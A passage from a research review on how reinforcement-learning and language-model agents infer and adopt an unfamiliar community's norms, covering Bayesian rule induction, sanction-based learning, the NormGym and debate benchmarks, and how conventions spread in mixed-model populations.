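Lerer and Peysakhovich tested only games in which agents had no incentive to deviate from cooperation. Norms that go against an agent's own interests are harder to learn from examples. In the corridor, for example, agents would rather not pause and do so only to avoid punishment. If everyone complies, the examples show pausing but no punishment, so the simulated partners can't learn from them to punish. The agent then gains by not pausing wherever the examples have little influence on it. It could arrive keeping to the correct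 side but failing to pause.

### Rules as hypotheses

An agent that infers the rule behind a set of examples can follow it in situations the examples don't cover. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan define a norm as a function that labels an agent's history of situations and actions as compliant or not. One of their prohibitions bars agents from entering another agent's territory where there are apples, and one of their obligations requires agents that look like cleaners to clean the river within 20 steps once it is more than 30 per cent dirty.

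The newcomer starts with a list of 68 candidate rules and gives each a probability of 0.05. It assumes that the residents all know and share the same norms. Learning then works like this:

1. For each candidate rule ν, the newcomer plans as a resident following ν would, which gives every action *a* a value *Q*ν(*a*). Breaking a prohibition lowers this value by 1.
2. It takes the probability of each action under that rule to be proportional to exp(*Q*ν(*a*)).
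3. When a resident acts, the newcomer multiplies the rule's current probability by the probability of that action under the rule. It does the same for the case without the rule, and rescales so that the two add up to 1.
4. It obeys every rule whose probability has reached 0.95.

If two actions are equally good except that one breaks the rule, a resident following the rule chooses the permitted one with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73. Without the rule, the probability is 0.5. Each time the newcomer sees a resident choose the permitted action, the odds that the rule exists are multiplied by 1.46, so it needs 16 such choices to raise its probability for the rule from 0.05 to 0.95. If the forbidden action would also have earned the resident an apple worth 1, ten are enough, because acting against one's own interest is stronger evidence of a norm.

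In the experiments, a newcomer watched three experienced residents for 300 steps:

| Norms in force | Share of these norms that the newcomer learned | Share of the rules it learned that were real norms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 6% |
| 3 | 83% | 18% |
| 5 | 83% | 32% |

With five norms in force, the newcomer ended up with about 13 rules, four of which were real. Some of the extra rules did no harm. For example, an agent that cleans the river whenever it is more than 30 per cent dirty also obeys the rule to clean it at 40 per cent. The method scores each rule separately, so it accepts both.

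The newcomer also missed a real obligation for farmers to pay the cleaners in apples. Its average confidence in this rule was only 0.4 after 300 steps. Farmers had to chase the cleaners to pay them, and when the farmers failed, the newcomer often took this as a sign that the rule didn't exist.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan compare their method's 300 steps with the millions that reinforcement learners need to acquire norms. This comparison somewhat overstates their method's advantage, because their newcomer starts with a model of its surroundings, a way to plan, a motivation to comply and a list of candidate norms that includes the correct ones.

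### How much one sanction counts

None of these residents punished anyone, but *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification*, by Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues, also uses sanctions as evidence. Its learner tracks the odds of each candidate rule against the hypothesis that there are no norms, and updates them after every observation.

The learner assumes that a resident first decides whether to comply. If the resident complies, it picks at random among the permitted ways to reach its goal. Otherwise, it picks at random among all the ways, permitted or not. In the experiments, the learner also assumed that others notice 99 per cent of violations and punish 99 per cent of those they notice. After any step, there is a further 1 per cent chance of a punishment unrelated to norms.

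In a worked example set in the corridor, the candidate norms are "keep left" and "pause before passing", each with prior odds of 0.05. A resident can pass in four ways, on either side and with or without a pause. Suppose residents decide to comply 70 per cent of the time.

If there is a keep-left norm, the probability that a resident keeps left and pauses is 0.7 × ½ + 0.3 × ¼ = 0.425. Without norms it is 0.25, so seeing a resident do both multiplies the odds of a keep-left norm by 1.7. The same calculation applies to a norm of pausing.

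| Observation | Factor for "keep left" | Factor for "pause" | Odds of "keep left" | Odds of "pause" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any observation | – | – | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| A resident keeps left and pauses, and nobody punishes it | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0.085 | 0.085 |
| Another resident does the same | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| A resident keeps left without pausing, and another punishes it | 1.7 | 29.4 | 0.25 | 4.2 |

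The factor of 29.4 combines two pieces of evidence. Seeing a resident skip the pause multiplies the odds that the norm exists by 0.3, because residents would be less likely to skip it if the norm existed. Seeing the resident punished multiplies the odds by 98, because a punishment has a probability of about 0.98 if skipping the pause broke a norm and 0.01 if it didn't. Together they are stronger evidence than six compliant acts but weaker than seven.

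How much an agent learns from seeing a violation punished depends on how often residents break the norm. If residents comply 99 per cent of the time, seeing a violation multiplies the odds that the norm exists by 0.01, and seeing it punished only brings the odds back to roughly where they were. An unpunished violation is very strong evidence against the norm. Even with 70 per cent compliance, it divides the odds by about 170.

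The learner therefore has to know how reliably the group punishes. In the earlier example of the red visitor, residents left red agents unpunished 88 per cent of the time. A learner that expects them to punish nearly every violation would soon conclude that being red is safe.

Cranefield and colleagues tested the method on agents moving through a network of 35 points. After 20 observations with a violation rate of 1 per cent, about 65 per cent of the routes the learner chose complied with the real norms, and it allowed itself about 96 per cent of the compliant routes. With a violation rate of 30 per cent, the figures were 67 and 85 per cent. The learner needed few observations, but about a third of the routes it chose broke a norm, so a visitor using the method could still be punished often.

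### Working back from the punishment

An older method, by Savarimuthu and colleagues, infers norms from sanctions. The learner stores the events it sees and collects the sequences that led up to a punishment. If the group forbids an event, that event should keep appearing in these sequences.

Obligations are harder to find, because the offence is something the agent didn't do. Suppose waiters shout at some customers as they leave a restaurant. The sequences of events before the shouting all contain "pay, leave". The learner then searches the sequences without shouting for longer versions of "pay, leave" and finds "pay, tip, leave". Tipping becomes a candidate obligation, which the learner can check by asking another agent.

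Learning norms from sanctions requires no model of what residents want or how they plan, but the learner must be able to recognise a sanction. It also learns little from a group that rarely breaks its rules. In Cranefield and colleagues' comparison, this older method wrongly ruled out nearly all the permitted routes after 20 observations. They note that the test used norms written in their own rule language, which may have put the older method at a disadvantage.

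No amount of evidence can raise the probability of a rule that isn't on an agent's list of candidates. *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling* (2021) replaces the list with a grammar that can generate infinitely many rules. The search starts with a random rule, repeatedly rewrites part of it, and tends to keep changes that help it explain the observations. Longer rules start with lower probabilities, which discourages needless clauses. In a simulated task where a robot arm sorted coloured blocks, the search found the real norm.

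Language models may not need an explicit list of norms. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) treats them as approximately Bayesian learners, which predict what others will do from the history in their context. Its argument still requires that the model never assign zero probability to something the others do.

| Method | What the agent must see | What it needs beforehand |
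|---|---|---|
| Self-play with examples | A few situations and the residents' actions in them | A simulator with the right rewards |
| Self-play with added actions | Fewer complete examples, plus many actions without situations | The same |
| Bayesian rule induction | Residents' actions and the situations they face | Candidate rules and a model of how residents plan |
| Bayesian updating with sanctions | Residents' actions and any punishments | Candidate rules, possible plans, and rates of compliance and punishment |
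| Sequence mining | Events leading up to punishments, and similar events without them | A way to recognise punishments |
| Search over a grammar | Residents carrying out a task | A grammar for rules and an estimate of how often residents break them |

### Habit or norm?

Residents may do something regularly without expecting it of anyone. In Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's experiments, newcomers learned a rule against moving when the river was more than 55 per cent dirty, although the residents had no such rule. The residents cleaned the river regularly, so it never became that dirty, and the newcomers never saw anyone move in those conditions.

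Sanctions help separate the two, but not perfectly. A paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) points out that people often punish by mistake, too late, or out of revenge. In a feud between followers of two fair rules, a visitor might see one player fine another in revenge for a fine, and wrongly conclude that the group forbids fines.

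A behaviour is also less likely to reflect a norm if it has another explanation. Wynn and colleagues note that children copy unnecessary actions because they take them to be norms, and copy them less when they can see another reason for them. An agent could similarly check whether a resident would have acted the same way out of self-interest, which is roughly what the planning step in Bayesian rule induction does.

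Fukushima and Puphal use a hierarchy of agents to look for individual conventions in trained policies and in human play. The lowest level takes past actions at face value, and higher levels infer more from them. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) argues that researchers studying societies of language models should make the agents' expectations observable and isolate the mechanisms that shape them, instead of treating similar behaviour as proof of a norm.

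Prior beliefs can also hide the difference. In *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019), a Bayesian model closely predicted how people infer norms, but many participants were certain that a norm existed before they had seen anyone act. A visitor could likewise assume from the start that its home norms apply. If the residents happen to behave as those norms require, nothing it sees will correct the mistake.

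A visitor can comply before it is sure a norm exists. With the corridor's payoffs and certain punishment, it should pause once it thinks a norm is more than 30 per cent likely, far below the 95 per cent threshold in the experiments. It can also test the norm by breaking it once. When it thinks the norm is 50 per cent likely, the test is worthwhile on average if at least two more meetings will follow.

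If every agent is learning, a rule that one infers by mistake can become a real norm. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan started three learners with no norms. The learners watched each other, tried out possible rules and gradually agreed on some, many of which served no purpose.

### Groups that disagree

These methods mostly assume that the residents share one convention or set of norms. If half of them keep left and half keep right, self-play with equal numbers of examples from each half would probably settle on one side by chance. Tucker and colleagues' method would push the agent to match the overall proportions, which it could do by switching sides at random.

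The Bayesian learner in the worked example can do worse and end up with two norms that conflict. Suppose it sees one resident on each side of the corridor, and sees the opposing faction punish each of them. The resident on the left multiplies the odds of a keep-left norm by 1.7, and the punished resident on the right multiplies them by 29.4, so they rise fifty-fold. The odds of a keep-right norm rise just as much. Because the learner compares each norm separately with the case of no norms, it becomes confident in both, and together they forbid both sides of the corridor. If nobody punishes anyone, it rejects both norms. Cranefield and colleagues left conflicting norms for later work.

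A conditional rule would fit better, such as "agents with a red badge keep left and the others keep right". Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's list contains rules that depend on an agent's appearance, so a newcomer could learn such a rule if it was on the list and the factions looked different. The newcomer would still have to work out which badge the residents think it wears. Cranefield and colleagues suggest discounting agents that often punish trustworthy members and giving more weight to those that punish untrustworthy ones. In a divided group, this would favour whichever faction the newcomer already trusted.

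*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) reviews methods for identifying norms. Its research questions include how to detect sub-communities and how agents can adjust to drifting norms without relearning everything.

Norms can drift just because a group's members are replaced. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan simulated six agents with limited lifespans and replaced each one that died with a newcomer that had to learn the norms by watching. A prohibition on eating too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps. Obligations were harder to pass on because each applied only to agents in a particular role, so newcomers had few chances to see them followed. Even with lifespans of 600 steps, the group forgot all its original obligations, leaving later newcomers nobody to learn them from.

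## How well do language-model agents learn an unfamiliar community's norms?

Language models learn many human norms from their training text. Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026), in *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, gave five older models thirty short stories about familiar norms, such as knocking before entering a room, and asked which norm applied and whether anybody broke it. The two best models, GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5VL, typically scored above 96 per cent.

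An agent visiting another population may meet norms that no text describes. It then needs normative competence, the ability to learn through interaction which norms a community enforces and to act on them. Two studies from late 2026 tested this with invented norms so that models couldn't rely on what they already knew. These norms were as arbitrary as the silly rules in Köster and colleagues' berry experiments.

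### A newcomer in a café

In NormGym, Li and colleagues put a newcomer run by a language model into a small grid world with five to nine scripted agents. Each agent wears orange, green or blue, and has to reach one place, such as a counter or a seat, and then leave by a door. One of 50 hidden norms applies to everybody:

| Family | Number of norms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Everyone must leave by the left door |
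| Procedure | 11 | Nobody may move on two turns in a row |
| Coordination | 16 | The queue starts one step to the right of the counter, then runs straight back |
| Allocation | 11 | Orange agents sit top left, green ones bottom left and blue ones bottom right |

The test works like this:

1. The newcomer spends 200 steps in a café. It gains 10 points for each goal and loses 20 for each violation. Any agent that breaks the norm shows a red cross for one step. One of the scripted agents ignores the norm, so there are violations to learn from.
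2. At every step the model chooses a move and writes down its best guess at the norm, with a confidence score.
3. The last guess is then frozen. The newcomer plays three new episodes in the café and three in a building it hasn't seen, such as a bank or a library.
4. An episode counts as a joint success if the newcomer reaches both goals without a single violation.

Li and colleagues arranged the test episodes so that taking the shortest route always breaks the norm. If the norm forbids using the bottom door, for instance, the newcomer's seat is close to that door. This prevents an agent from complying only because the shortest route happened to be allowed.

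| Newcomer | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All norms, café | All norms, new building |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4% | 48.5% | 66.7% | 30.3% | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4% | 45.5% | 20.8% | 48.5% | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1% | 0.0% | 37.5% | 15.2% | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100.0% | 84.8% | 91.7% | 84.8% | 90.7% | 88.7% |
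| Best human for each norm | 100.0% | 100.0% | 88.0% | 67.0% | 88.0% | 88.0% |

The errands were easy, and Claude Opus 5 completed 95.7 per cent of its goals in the café. GPT-5.6 Sol's joint success more than doubled when it was told the norm, so most of its failures came from not working out the norm. What the models did learn carried over fairly well to new buildings.

The ranking of the top two models is less certain than it looks in the table, because each model had only one learning run per norm and all its tests under that norm relied on the same final guess. Their order also varies by norm, with Claude Opus 5 far ahead on queues and GPT-5.6 Sol ahead on sharing out seats and doors. Both models are older than Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so current models may do better.

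The human figure also needs care, because Li and colleagues report only the best result for each norm. Fifty people each tried two of the 25 norms, so about four people tried each one. The figure shows that people can solve the tasks, as Li and colleagues intended, but not that an ordinary person beats Claude Opus 5. If every person had a 41 per cent chance of success with every norm, at least one of four would still succeed 88 per cent of the time.

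Four smaller open models had joint success of 3.3 per cent or less in the café. Li and colleagues also trained ordinary reinforcement learners from scratch for a million steps, one for each norm. Without penalties for violations and collisions, these agents reached nearly all their goals in the café but usually broke the norm on the way. With penalties, their joint success rose only to 8.0 or 12.7 per cent, depending on the type of network, and they reached few of their goals. They waited on more than half of their steps and did nothing else in about a fifth of the episodes, perhaps because waiting was the safest way to avoid penalties when they couldn't tell which moves the norm forbade.

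### Learning from one's own mistakes

Li and colleagues tracked how close each written guess came to the true norm. The stronger models' guesses improved quickly during the first 50 steps and then mostly stopped improving, although the models kept breaking the norm and being penalized for it.

The agents' guesses about the norms improved most after they violated a norm themselves, less after other agents did, and hardly at all after other agents complied. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must not move within six squares of anyone from another colour group. Between steps 40 and 96 it saw other agents make 173 such moves without a penalty, but it dropped the belief only after incurring a penalty itself. The Bayesian learner in the corridor example would have nearly ruled out such a norm after one unpunished violation.

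A visiting agent that learns only from its own violations has to offend its hosts to discover a norm, even when they have already shown that norm by punishing one another. Most human participants said they had relied either on watching others or equally on others' violations and their own.

The design of the test may exaggerate the difference. According to the published prompts, the model gets a written note when it is penalised, and its memory keeps up to five of its older penalties. Another agent's penalty appears for one step as a red cross in the picture. The written memory lists where the other agents stood but not whether anybody penalised them, unless the model mentioned it in its reasoning. A fairer comparison would record both kinds of penalty in the same form.

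The scores for the guesses also come from a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which was one of the newcomers. Thirty people checked 300 of its judgments. They agreed with about 70 per cent, disagreed with 14 per cent and were neutral about the rest. That seems good enough for broad trends but less so for small differences between models.

To see whether training could fix the problem, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. The most successful version practised both choosing a permitted move and judging whether another agent's move would break the norm. When asked directly about the held-out norms, it got 56.9 per cent of the moves right, up from 26.0, and 83.6 per cent of the judgments, up from 53.4. But when it had to enter a community and learn the norm for itself, joint success rose only from 0 to 13.7 per cent, about 7 of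 51 episodes. Its guesses still barely changed after it watched other agents.

So the model improved at parts of the task without learning to combine them. The exercises supplied the history and the question, whereas in the café the model had to decide what to look for and keep its guess up to date over 200 steps. Since the base model was small, the result is weak evidence of what the same training would do for a stronger one.

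### A debate that shuts out rule-breakers

In NormGym, a red cross marks the exact move that broke the norm. Wynn and colleagues tested newcomers with a vaguer sanction, silence, in *Reading the Room*.

A newcomer running on the small model Gemma-3 4B joins two residents running on GPT-5 nano. The group discusses 50 difficult multiple-choice questions one at a time, each over several rounds. A hidden norm governs how members write. It may require a check mark somewhere in the message, the invented word "drendal" in place of "and", or the word "true" exactly twice. If the newcomer's last message followed the norm, the residents share their answers and reasoning. If it didn't, they reply only "No response." The newcomer answers more questions correctly when it can see the residents' reasoning, so it has a reason to learn the norm. It mostly watches at first and takes part more as the discussions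 go on.

The simplest newcomer had a record of its last ten discussions in its prompt and nothing else. It rarely followed the norm, even when it ran on a Claude Sonnet model, and its accuracy on the questions stayed below 30 per cent. Wynn and colleagues conclude that memory alone isn't enough and that an agent needs a separate component for norms. They tried four of these "normative modules", each of which edits the newcomer's message before the residents see it:

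- Direct Edit shows a model some earlier discussions and asks it to rewrite the message in the same style, without stating any rule.
- Infer + Edit first writes a short description of the rule, then edits the message to fit it.
- The Contrastive module compares the residents' messages with newcomer messages that got no answer, and looks for the difference.
- The Theory of Mind module guesses what each resident believes the norm to be and how strongly it enforces it, then uses these guesses to revise its own.

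All of the modules helped in at least some cases, but the baseline was at a disadvantage in its prompt as well as in lacking a module. Its prompt tells it to debate, and to find constructive ways to restart the conversation if others won't engage, but never mentions a norm. The modules' prompts state that there is a rule to find, or at least a pattern to match. It would be useful to test the memory-only newcomer with one extra sentence in its prompt saying that the silence has a cause.

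The newcomer's own weakness matters less when it has a module, because the module can run on a different model. Messages followed the norm 68.5 per cent of the time on average when Gemma 4 31B did the inferring and editing, compared with 35.8 per cent for Qwen3 8B and 34.5 per cent for GPT-5 nano. Direct Edit was the most reliable module, at 61.4 per cent across models. Infer + Edit reached 63.3 per cent with Gemma 4 31B, but only 11.9 per cent with GPT-5 nano and 5.9 per cent with Qwen3 8B, presumably because a wrong description spoils every message edited to fit it.

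Success also depended on what the norm required:

| Requirement | Messages that followed the norm |
|---|---|
| Insert a symbol, an emoji or a fixed phrase | 61% |
| Put an invented word in a fixed place | about 45% |
| Use a word at least a certain number of times | 42% |
| Control the whole message, such as its length | 32% |
| Replace an ordinary word with an invented one | 30% |
| Use a word an exact number of times | 17% |

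These differences partly reflect how well the models carry out norms in writing, not how well they learn them. A model may correctly infer that "true" must appear exactly twice and then lose count. The Contrastive module's editing prompt also asks for plain text without special characters, while many of the norms require a symbol or an emoji, so some of its failures could come from following that instruction. NormGym separates learning a rule from carrying it out by including a comparison with a model that knows the norm. The debate experiments would benefit from the same control.

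### Copying what doesn't matter

Wynn and colleagues then gave individual residents habits unrelated to the norm, such as putting a star in messages or repeatedly using the word "side". Nobody punished a newcomer for leaving these out. The researchers counted an interaction as over-imitation if the newcomer copied any such habit.

Models that followed the norm better also copied more irrelevant habits (over-imitation), and many copied these habits more often than they followed the norm. In one case the norm was to include a lightning bolt, but the Theory of Mind module inferred that every message needed the lightning bolt, a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". Modules that took sanctions into account still copied irrelevant habits, though somewhat less.

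Including all four markers is reasonable when copying takes little effort, because the newcomer always gets an answer. But the newcomer also stops learning, because it never sees what happens when a marker is missing. If exactly one marker is required, the newcomer could identify it in two rounds by leaving out two markers, then one of the two remaining candidates. None of the modules plans experiments like this.

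To test whether models, like children, copy less when copying has a drawback, Wynn and colleagues gave residents long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet or setting out twelve numbered steps, and told the newcomer and its module to keep messages to 200 words or fewer. With Gemma 4 31B, the strongest of the module models, both accuracy and norm-following fell by more than half under every module. The most natural reading is that the models used up their words copying these habits, but the scores don't measure copying directly, and the long-winded residents also made the discussions harder to learn from.

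NormGym seems to suggest the opposite. Li and colleagues took eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had a perfect score and gave all the scripted agents an irrelevant habit, either leaving by the same door or pausing after every move. The model kept its perfect score on six of the eight and never mistook the habit for the norm. It did worse on the two norms that forbid using a door. On one of these, it interpreted the pauses as a sign of rules about queueing and giving way.

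The studies differ in several ways that could explain this. GPT-5.6 Sol is a much stronger model than the ones in the debates, and Li and colleagues chose norms it had already mastered. It could also recognize a red cross as marking a violation and trace it to one move, whereas the residents' silence could be a response to anything in a message. The norms also take different amounts of effort to copy, since pausing after every move slows the newcomer down, while adding a star takes one character.

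The two tests also measure slightly different things. A newcomer in NormGym can pick up a pointless habit and still score a joint success, as long as it reaches its goals in time and breaks no real norm. In their final guesses, the models stated many pointless rules. Of the rules Claude Opus 5 stated, 43 per cent had no basis in the norm, and another 29 per cent only repeated the task instructions. For one queueing norm, it described the queue correctly but added a compulsory exit route and several forbidden areas. GPT-5.6 Sol stated fewer rules, and about a third of them were at least partly right.

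The strongest models can often distinguish the real norm from other regularities, but they tend to infer additional rules that nobody enforces. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's Bayesian newcomer did the same. Following these unnecessary rules does little harm to a lone visitor, though the mistake could matter more if the visitor also began to enforce them.

### Repeated meetings

Newcomers seem to do better when they get explicit feedback and write down what they learned. *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions* (Liu, Reichart and Korhonen, 2026) tests six small models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, in conversations set in China, France, Japan, New Zealand and Saudi Arabia. The learner tries to get something from a larger model playing a local person, and succeeds only if it shows the right manners. It isn't told what those manners are. After each conversation, a judge gives the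 learner a reputation score of −1, 0 or 1.

With one kind of memory, the model reviews each conversation and the change in its reputation, then writes down general rules, such as presenting a business card with both hands. Before the next conversation, it retrieves its notes from the most similar earlier conversations. This helped models follow local norms more often in later conversations, both in English and in other languages, and some of the benefit carried over to new situations. This memory sustained learning better than one that the model could update at every turn.

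Unlike the memory-only debater, these learners had instructions to extract norms and a score to check them against. Their task was also easier. The norms were real, and the models may have known them from training, so a poor score might only have led the models to recall them. In the main experiment, each learner saw the same situations three times, and the first notes it retrieved were always from the same situation.

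Outside such experiments, agents may adopt local habits mostly by copying. *MoltNet* (2026) examined 189 communities on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found recurring, norm-like patterns of posting in 130 of them. Agents there also wrote objections when others broke the pattern. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (2026) examined 17 choices between competing forms of writing on a wiki and found that agents' exposure to each form predicted which one they used. But a community can also have distinctive habits because agents join communities that already suit them. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (2026) favours this explanation for the distinct language of AI communities. A test can separate adaptation from this kind of self-selection by assigning the newcomer to a community.

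### Unlearning a home norm

None of the newcomers in NormGym or the debates arrived with a conflicting norm, and Liu and colleagues deliberately gave their learner no cultural identity. These tests therefore measure how well a model learns a norm when it has nothing to unlearn. An agent from a population that keeps right has to learn that its hosts keep left and also stop keeping right. No published experiment appears to have taught a language-model agent one community's norm and then moved it to a community with a conflicting one.

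Some experiments on changing rules come close to testing how well models learn unfamiliar norms. In a card-sorting test, a player learns to match cards by colour, and the rule then changes to shape without warning. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports a 2024 result in which GPT-3.5 Turbo made only 25.1 per cent of its matches correctly after the change. Later models can do much better. In a learning task described in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026), the correct responses reversed without notice. Both people and language models kept giving the old responses at first, but under some conditions a single error made them switch all their responses, including those they hadn't yet tried under the new rule.

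A tool that stops working is closer to what agents meet in practice. Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, gave agents three groups of interchangeable scheduling tools, only one of which worked at any time. After some turns the working group changed, and the only sign was that calls to the old tools began to fail. Some models settled into a routine and kept using tools that no longer worked. GPT-5.5 usually completed the task, but often by calling old and new tools together. When the change was to a group that had never worked before, GPT-5.5 completed 87 per cent of the turns, although only a quarter of its calls went to the right group.

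An agent visiting another population can't hedge by following both its old norm and the local one. An extra call to a broken tool does no harm, but an agent can't keep left and right in a corridor at the same time, and following its old habit may itself be an offence.

Ye also tried telling the agents to reuse whatever had worked most recently and to switch after a failure. On a scale where 1 means every call after every change went to the working tools, this raised GPT-5.5's score from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 0.38 to 0.74. Two weaker models hardly improved. The stronger models could evidently drop a routine, but didn't do so fully unless told to. The same instruction might help a visiting agent if its hosts keep to their own norms, but not if they switch too.

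Habits from training may be harder to drop than routines picked up during a task. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), people and language models described abstract shapes to each other, and people often proposed short names that their AI partners didn't adopt. On the wiki, agents seldom used locally invented words they hadn't been exposed to, but their own ways of capitalising and writing numbers didn't depend on exposure in the same way. In *Inverse IFEval*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) ask whether models can set aside conventions from training when an instruction requires it. In a norm clash, however, the model would have to notice the need without an instruction.

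Researchers could use two of NormGym's existing norms, walking clockwise around the room and walking anticlockwise, to test directly how learning one norm affects learning a conflicting one. They could let a newcomer learn the first norm, move it to a community with the second, and compare it with a newcomer that had learned no norm before. A third newcomer, which had first learned an unrelated rule about doors, would show whether any difference came from the conflict or just from having an earlier rule in memory.

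The newcomer would also need a way to sanction others. Otherwise, the test would miss a model that follows the new norm but would still penalise its neighbours for doing the same, like the berry-game visitor that plants blue but keeps its old classifier. Li and colleagues consider adjusting which behaviour one sanctions to be part of normative competence, but neither their newcomers nor those in the debates can punish anybody.

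## Whose convention prevails when different language models are mixed?

In NormGym and the debates, the residents kept to one norm, so only the newcomer could adapt. When several language models share a population and can all adapt, either side may adopt the other's norm. The majority usually has the advantage, but some models change their habits less readily than others.

### Three models and three meaningless labels

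Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is the Influencer?*, built populations of 24 agents from a large, a medium and a small model of the same family, with eight copies of each. One population, for example, combined Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model started with its own label, a meaningless string such as "fmhja". The game works like this:

1. Each agent has a memory of 20 labels, which the researchers fill with its model's own label.
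2. At each step, a program picks one agent at random as the speaker and another as the listener.
3. The speaker reads its memory and says one of the three labels.
4. The listener adds that label to its memory and drops the oldest one.

The prompt doesn't mention a reward or a goal of agreement, yet the populations almost always agreed. In the three model families with public weights, 323 of 324 trials ended with everyone using the same label.

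The researchers ran 108 trials for each of seven model families. By chance, each label would win a third of the time. In every family the large model's label won most often, followed by the medium model's and the small model's. The label of the largest Gemma 4 model won 78 per cent of its trials. In the three families with public weights, the smallest model's label won only 7 to 9 per cent.

The larger model also had the advantage when only two models shared a population, with 12 copies of each and a shorter memory of six labels:

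| Larger model | Smaller model | Trials won by the larger model's label |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini | 32 of 48 (67%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39 of 48 (81%) |
| Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 4 E4B | 32 of 48 (67%) |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | Qwen 3.5 35B | 40 of 48 (83%) |

When the researchers mixed three models of similar size from different families, the result was much closer. Gemma 4 31B won 39 per cent of trials, Qwen 2.5 32B won 36 per cent and Qwen 3.5 27B won 25 per cent. The first two won at similar rates even though Gemma 4 31B scores 85 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and Qwen 2.5 32B scores 69 per cent. A model's influence may therefore depend less on its general ability than on how it uses its memory.

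### Why the larger model's label spreads

Minegishi and colleagues explain the result by how strongly each model favours the majority in its memory. They call this its assertion strength, *w*. Suppose a label fills a share *m* of an agent's memory, and one other label fills the rest. The agent then says the first label with probability

*m* + *w m*(1 − *m*)(2*m* − 1)

If *w* is 0, the agent says each label as often as it appears in its memory. The fitted strength is 3.44 for the largest Gemma 4 model and 2.52 for the smallest. When a label fills 60 per cent of its memory, the largest model says it 77 per cent of the time and the smallest 72 per cent. The largest model therefore keeps repeating its own label for longer after it starts to hear others, which fills the other agents' memories with that label.

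For the whole population, the researchers use the replicator equation, which comes from evolutionary game theory and describes how types that do better than average become more common:

d*x*ₖ/dτ = *x*ₖ (*w*ₖ*x*ₖ − Σ *w*ₗ*x*ₗ²)

Here *x*ₖ is label *k*'s share of what the agents say, and *w*ₖ is the strength of the model that started with it. In one unit of time τ, an agent replaces its whole memory. The product *w*ₖ*x*ₖ is the label's pull, and the sum is the average pull of all the labels, weighted by their shares. A label spreads if its pull is above average, so it gains from being common and from having started with a strong model.

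With two labels, let *x* be the share of the stronger model's label. For the two Gemma 4 models, the equation becomes

d*x*/dτ = *x*(1 − *x*) [3.44*x* − 2.52(1 − *x*)]

The bracket is positive when *x* is above 2.52/(3.44 + 2.52), or about 42 per cent. The stronger model's label therefore spreads from an even start, at first by about 11.5 percentage points per unit of time, but declines if it starts at 40 per cent. The larger model's advantage makes up for a small shortfall in numbers, but a single large model among 23 small ones would be far below the threshold. Once the residents' label filled most of the large model's memory, the model's strength would lead it to favour that label over its own.

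The equation leaves out chance, so it predicts that the larger Gemma model wins every evenly mixed trial, but the model won between 67 and 90 per cent of them, depending on the length of the agents' memory. Chance matters more when memory is short, because each label an agent hears then replaces a larger share of what it remembers.

The equation also assigns each label the strength of the model that started with it, even after other models have adopted it. This fits poorly with the trials that the small model wins, because the large model ends up helping to spread the small model's label. When the researchers used each agent's own strength instead, the equation described those trials better but no longer predicted a winner. They also estimated the strengths from the same trials that the equation is meant to explain. A more independent test of the 42 per cent threshold would be to start populations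 with unequal numbers of each model.

An agent's model can also affect its standing in freer conversation. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (Roytburg and Ippolito, 2026) found that in a simulated social network, the engagement an agent received depended more on its underlying model than on its assigned persona. Engagement is only a rough sign of influence, though, since agents can reply to a post without adopting the poster's habits.

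### Groups that stay divided

Minegishi and colleagues' agents met at random, but designers of real systems often decide which agents talk to each other. *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations* (Saab and Abdallah, 2026) tests how much this matters. Ten agents choose among ten meaningless labels for 200 rounds and try to match their partners. Each agent's prompt lists up to ten recent meetings, with its own label, its partner's label and whether they matched. The models are fairly old and have between 1 and 32 billion parameters.

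Because the models' weights are public, the researchers could read off how likely each agent was to choose each label, and so measure how similar any two agents' preferences were. Under "similarity routing", the program pairs two agents only if their preferences in the previous round were close enough. This can leave some agents without a partner, so the researchers added controls that separate the effect of being left out from the effect of meeting only similar agents. The results for a mixture of four models were:

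| How the program paired agents | Runs that ended in agreement |
|---|---|
| Similar agents only, some left out | 21 of 189 |
| The same participants in each round, with random partners | 31 of 189 |
| The same number of pairs, with random participants and partners | 78 of 189 |
| All ten agents, with partners as similar as possible | 0 of 27 |

In each row, a third of the runs gave agents no record of earlier meetings, and none of those runs ended in agreement.

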